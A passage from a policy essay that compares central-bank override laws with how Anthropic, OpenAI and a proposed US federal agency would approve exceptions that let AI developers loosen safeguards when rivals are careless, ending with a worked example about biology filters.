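| Britain (1998 act) | The Treasury, after consulting the governor, if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | Order goes to Parliament, and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve | Three months |
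| Canada (since 1967) | The finance minister, with cabinet approval, after consulting the governor | Directive appears in the official gazette and goes to Parliament within 15 days | Stated in the directive |
| Australia (1959 act) | The cabinet, on the treasurer's recommendation, after trying to agree with the bank's board | Order goes to Parliament with statements from both the government and the board | None fixed |
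| New Zealand (1989 act, replaced in 2021 by one with a similar power) | The cabinet, on the finance minister's advice | Order is public and goes to Parliament | 12 months, renewable |

No government has used any of them. As in Lohmann's model, that doesn't mean they have no effect.

Canada's government gained the power to overrule the central bank after a dispute over who was responsible for monetary policy. In 1961 the government disliked the tight monetary policy of the bank's governor, James Coyne, but had no accepted way to overrule him, so it introduced a bill to remove him from office. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. Under the later law, a minister who disagrees with the bank must put specific instructions in writing and publish them, so voters know whom to blame for the result.

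Australia's version of the government override has the most useful detail for AI developers. The central bank's board writes down why it disagrees, and Parliament receives that statement with the order. A 2023 review recommended abolishing the power, but Parliament kept it when it reformed the bank in 2024.

In most of these arrangements, and in the Treasury's approval of Fed lending under Section 13(3), one body asks for the exception, another approves it, and both leave a public record. Two institutions therefore have to defend the exception, and outsiders can see who did what. The separation doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the approving government often wants loose money itself.

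### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to develop or release a model. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This is close to the pattern in central banking, because the executives ask for approval, two other bodies grant it, and the company publishes the report.

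The policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role in a report. It makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about interpretation, so presumably that officer decides, probably with the chief executive. Executives who prefer to avoid a vote could therefore write a report that uses marginal risk only as a supporting argument. The board and the Trust would still receive the report and could object, but the procedure doesn't require the executives to wait for them.

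The Trust has some ways to check what the executives tell it. Since April 2026 it can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and Anthropic says it should avoid teams that depend entirely on companies like itself. But the board and the Trust could vote before they see the review, because Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the two bodies, then gives the reviewers 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before they vote, and may later require this.

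The Trust has a vote on a report that relies on marginal risk. Changing the policy itself is easier, since the board only has to consult the Trust before approving an amendment, even one that would remove that vote.

If the Trust refused to approve such a report, the executives could propose an amendment that made the board's approval enough. If the board agreed, it could adopt the amendment over the Trust's objection, publish it on the day it took effect, and then approve the same report, all without Anthropic breaking a rule. In Lohmann's model, the equivalent would be a government that can lower the cost of overriding the banker whenever it wants to override her.

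This may be hard to do, because the board would have to side publicly with the executives against the Trust. The Trust also influences the board's membership. Anthropic announced in 2023 that the Trust would eventually choose a majority of the directors, though it added that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the Trust's consent. A simple fix would be to require the Trust's approval for any amendment to the approval rules. Short of that, Anthropic could copy Australia and publish the Trust's objections next to the amended text. At present it promises to publish only the new version and a list of the differences.

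### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses safeguards before a release, recommends what to do. The chief executive or someone he designates decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Since 2024 the committee has also been able to delay a release.

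OpenAI's framework names no special decision-maker for the competitor clause, so the usual process presumably determines whether its four conditions hold. The advisory group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board may step in later. Anthropic requires more votes when the argument relies heavily on marginal risk, whereas OpenAI requires more evidence but still only leadership's decision.

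OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, follows the same pattern. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate". Several executives and the group may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval. The company's lawyers oversee the process. In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations may be reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that not all of them are.

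It is also unclear who assembles the evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. This arrangement may suit a clause that applies to one capability area at a time, but one of the four conditions concerns the overall risk of severe harm, so somebody has to combine the risks across areas.

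### Six candidates

Invoking an exception requires establishing whether a rival is careless and deciding whether that justifies more risk to the public. Different people are good at each task. A chief executive usually knows little about the rival's conduct and has a large personal stake in the decision about risk.

| Who invokes | Information | Speed | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
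| Chief executive | Best on the company's own models, poor on rivals | Hours | Severe | Answers to the board and shareholders |
| Board | Mostly what management shows it | Days | Serious | Answers to shareholders |
| Independent trust | Same, plus any reviews it requests | Days to weeks | Small | Unelected, but chosen for a public purpose |
| Outside evaluators | Can test several companies' models | Weeks | Depends on who pays them | Expertise only |
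| Government | Can compel disclosure if it has the staff | Weeks to months | Elections, rivalry with other states | Strongest |
| Several developers together | Each knows its own models | Weeks | All may gain by loosening together | Weak outside the industry |

Speed should carry less weight in AI safety frameworks than in monetary policy. A bank run can ruin a sound bank in a day, so permission that takes a month would come too late for a central bank to help. A developer that waits a month to loosen a filter loses some customers. Delay is dangerous mostly when a developer wants to tighten its safeguards, and nobody proposes requiring permission for that. Anthropic delayed its next model on its own authority. A sensible rule could therefore let one person tighten safeguards but require several people to approve loosening them.

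The argument for letting the chief executive invoke the clause is that responsibility is clear. If one named person invokes it and the result is bad, shareholders, journalists and courts know whom to question. Peel relied on a similar idea when he expected men to take responsibility without a statute to protect them. But those men were ministers who had to face Parliament within weeks, and they were exempting the Bank from the rule, not themselves.

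A board can remove a chief executive who misleads it, and directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic are allowed to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. But directors work part-time and rely on management's documents. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, its directors also face investors who may dislike a long delay.

A trust whose members own no shares has less reason to approve an exception, but how much protection it adds depends on whether it has its own evidence. As an invented example, suppose management backs 40 percent of the unjustified requests that staff bring to it. If a trust with its own sources passes 20 percent of those, 8 percent of all unjustified requests get through. If the trust sees only management's report, which relies on a case that already convinced management, it might pass 80 percent, and 32 percent get through. The Trust's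 right to order an outside review is therefore more important than it looks, and it matters that the review might arrive after the vote.

Of the private parties that might be allowed to invoke an exception, only outside evaluators could test a developer's models and its rival's under the same conditions, and only if enough companies let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz calls the promise excellent but thinks it has not been fully kept in practice, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

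Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, co-founded Open Philanthropy, which it describes as one of METR's funders. Anthropic's conflict rules wouldn't catch this connection, because they cover a reviewer's own staff and superiors but not its funders. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the firm doesn't depend on Anthropic, though the team that does the work might.

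Even fully independent evaluators are better suited to certifying the trigger than to granting the exception. They can establish that a rival's filters fail, which is a question of fact. But nobody chose them to make the political judgement of whether the public should accept more danger as a result.

A body of several developers could do what the naval powers did and ask the accused company directly. Unlike the other candidates, rivals have a motive to look hard for flaws in a request, because a company that keeps its safeguards in place loses customers when a competitor gets permission to drop its own. That motive disappears if the body can loosen the rule for everybody at once. All its members would then save money, and the harm would fall on people outside the body.

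### Amodei's proposal for a government power

A government can compel every domestic developer to open its records, and voters can remove that government. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is in danger if even one company backs away from its voluntary commitments.

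Two of the principles would let an agency stop a company. Under one, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine new models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, the government could then block a model's release, training or internal use after a defined administrative process. Under the other, the pacing principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent.

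The speed limit is a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer may use a new model to build later ones. The agency could lengthen it substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.

None of the five principles is a competitor clause, which would let a company loosen its safeguards because a rival had none. Under a law based on these principles, a company that wanted to do this would have to persuade the agency to lower the requirement for everyone or leave it unenforced, so the agency would make the decision.

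This goes well beyond what Anthropic was circulating a month earlier. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed letting the government block or deter dangerous releases, but warned against overly broad power. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's draft bill let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Private evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, with states free to go further.

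Some critics think the power would be too great. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, who says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the switch. The defined process would partly answer this concern, depending on what it contains. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and require the government to act through the courts before halting a system. That would protect companies from arbitrary agency decisions, but judges might take months, and someone would have to decide whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

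Another complaint is that the rules would protect the companies that helped write them, because large developers can afford the lawyers and small ones can't. Amodei says he wants rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Hot Air quotes a critic who objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷ and the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶. If that is right, the threshold contradicts Amodei's stated aim, but a legislature could fix it by changing one number, which would greatly weaken the objection to the blocking power itself.

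The objection about China is harder to answer. An American agency can't block a Chinese model, and Hot Air points out that Chinese companies released new flagship models almost every month in 2026. Amodei proposes slowing China's progress with stricter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, which he thinks would preserve enough of an American lead to allow some caution. Competition with China could also affect how a government uses its power. InfoCom notes that President Donald Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. A government that thinks it is in a race is in much the same position as a chief executive, and it may approve every exception that a domestic company requests.

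Others think the proposal is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting period into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. If the ratio of about two days of delay per day of waiting held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The result depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but it suggests that the agency's power to lengthen the wait matters far more than the initial length.

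Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Under such a ban, no official could invoke an exception unless Congress changed the law.

The agency also needs enough capacity to review requests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different federal plan, under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and developers may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. It concluded that such a gate is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. The same would apply to exceptions. If unanswered requests count as approved, an understaffed agency will approve nearly everything, but if they count as refused, companies will complain that its backlog is deciding the race. The institute also suggests that because there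 are only about five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Congress would have to pass the law first. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster are probably within reach after the Democrats' large gains in November. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers pretty hard at current levels of concern. So for some time the practical choice may be between the private candidates.

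### One request under two procedures

Suppose Company B releases a weakly filtered model that can help novices make a known biological weapon. Company A sells an equally capable model with strict filters, but these also turn away many legitimate biologists, who are moving to B. A's staff estimate, as in the earlier example, that 90 of every 100 would-be attackers could get what they need from B's model, so looser filters at A would let through only 1.5 more on average.

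Under a procedure like OpenAI's, A's staff write up the evidence on Monday. An internal group recommends the change on Wednesday, the chief executive approves it on Thursday, and A announces on Friday that it has adjusted its safeguards. The board committee reads about the change at its next meeting.

Now suppose the estimate was out of date. B had corrected its filters the day after A's test, and only 40 of the 100 attackers can still use its model. A's change affects the other 60 and lets through nine more attackers instead of the estimated 1.5. Nobody is required to test B's model again, and the exception has no end date. Company C reads A's announcement and starts to wonder whether it now has a careless rival too.

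Under the pattern from central banking, A instead sends its request and evidence to an agency on Monday and publishes a summary within a week. Licensed evaluators test the current version of B's model and ask B for its side. B replies that it has fixed the problem. The evaluators find the figure of 40, and the agency refuses the request three weeks after A made it. A has lost some customers. B has a reason to improve its filters further, because it knows that it is being examined and that the result will be public.

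The slower procedure works less well if B has published its model's weights, because anyone who has them can remove the filters and B can't correct anything. The evaluators confirm the figure of 90, and the agency lets A loosen its biology filters, down to a stated minimum, for 90 days. The facts will be the same each time A applies to renew, so by the second or third application the agency should stop granting exceptions and decide what the rule should be for everybody.

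Three weeks is sometimes too long. Suppose criminals use B's model to attack hospitals' computer systems, and A wants to give the hospitals' security staff a less restricted version of its own model. A chief executive could arrange this in a day. Britain's override law combines the two procedures, because the Treasury's order takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. A developer could likewise loosen a filter immediately and announce it the same day, but have to restore the filter if the approver didn't confirm the change within a few weeks. This procedure should not apply to protections against theft, because nobody can recall a stolen model.
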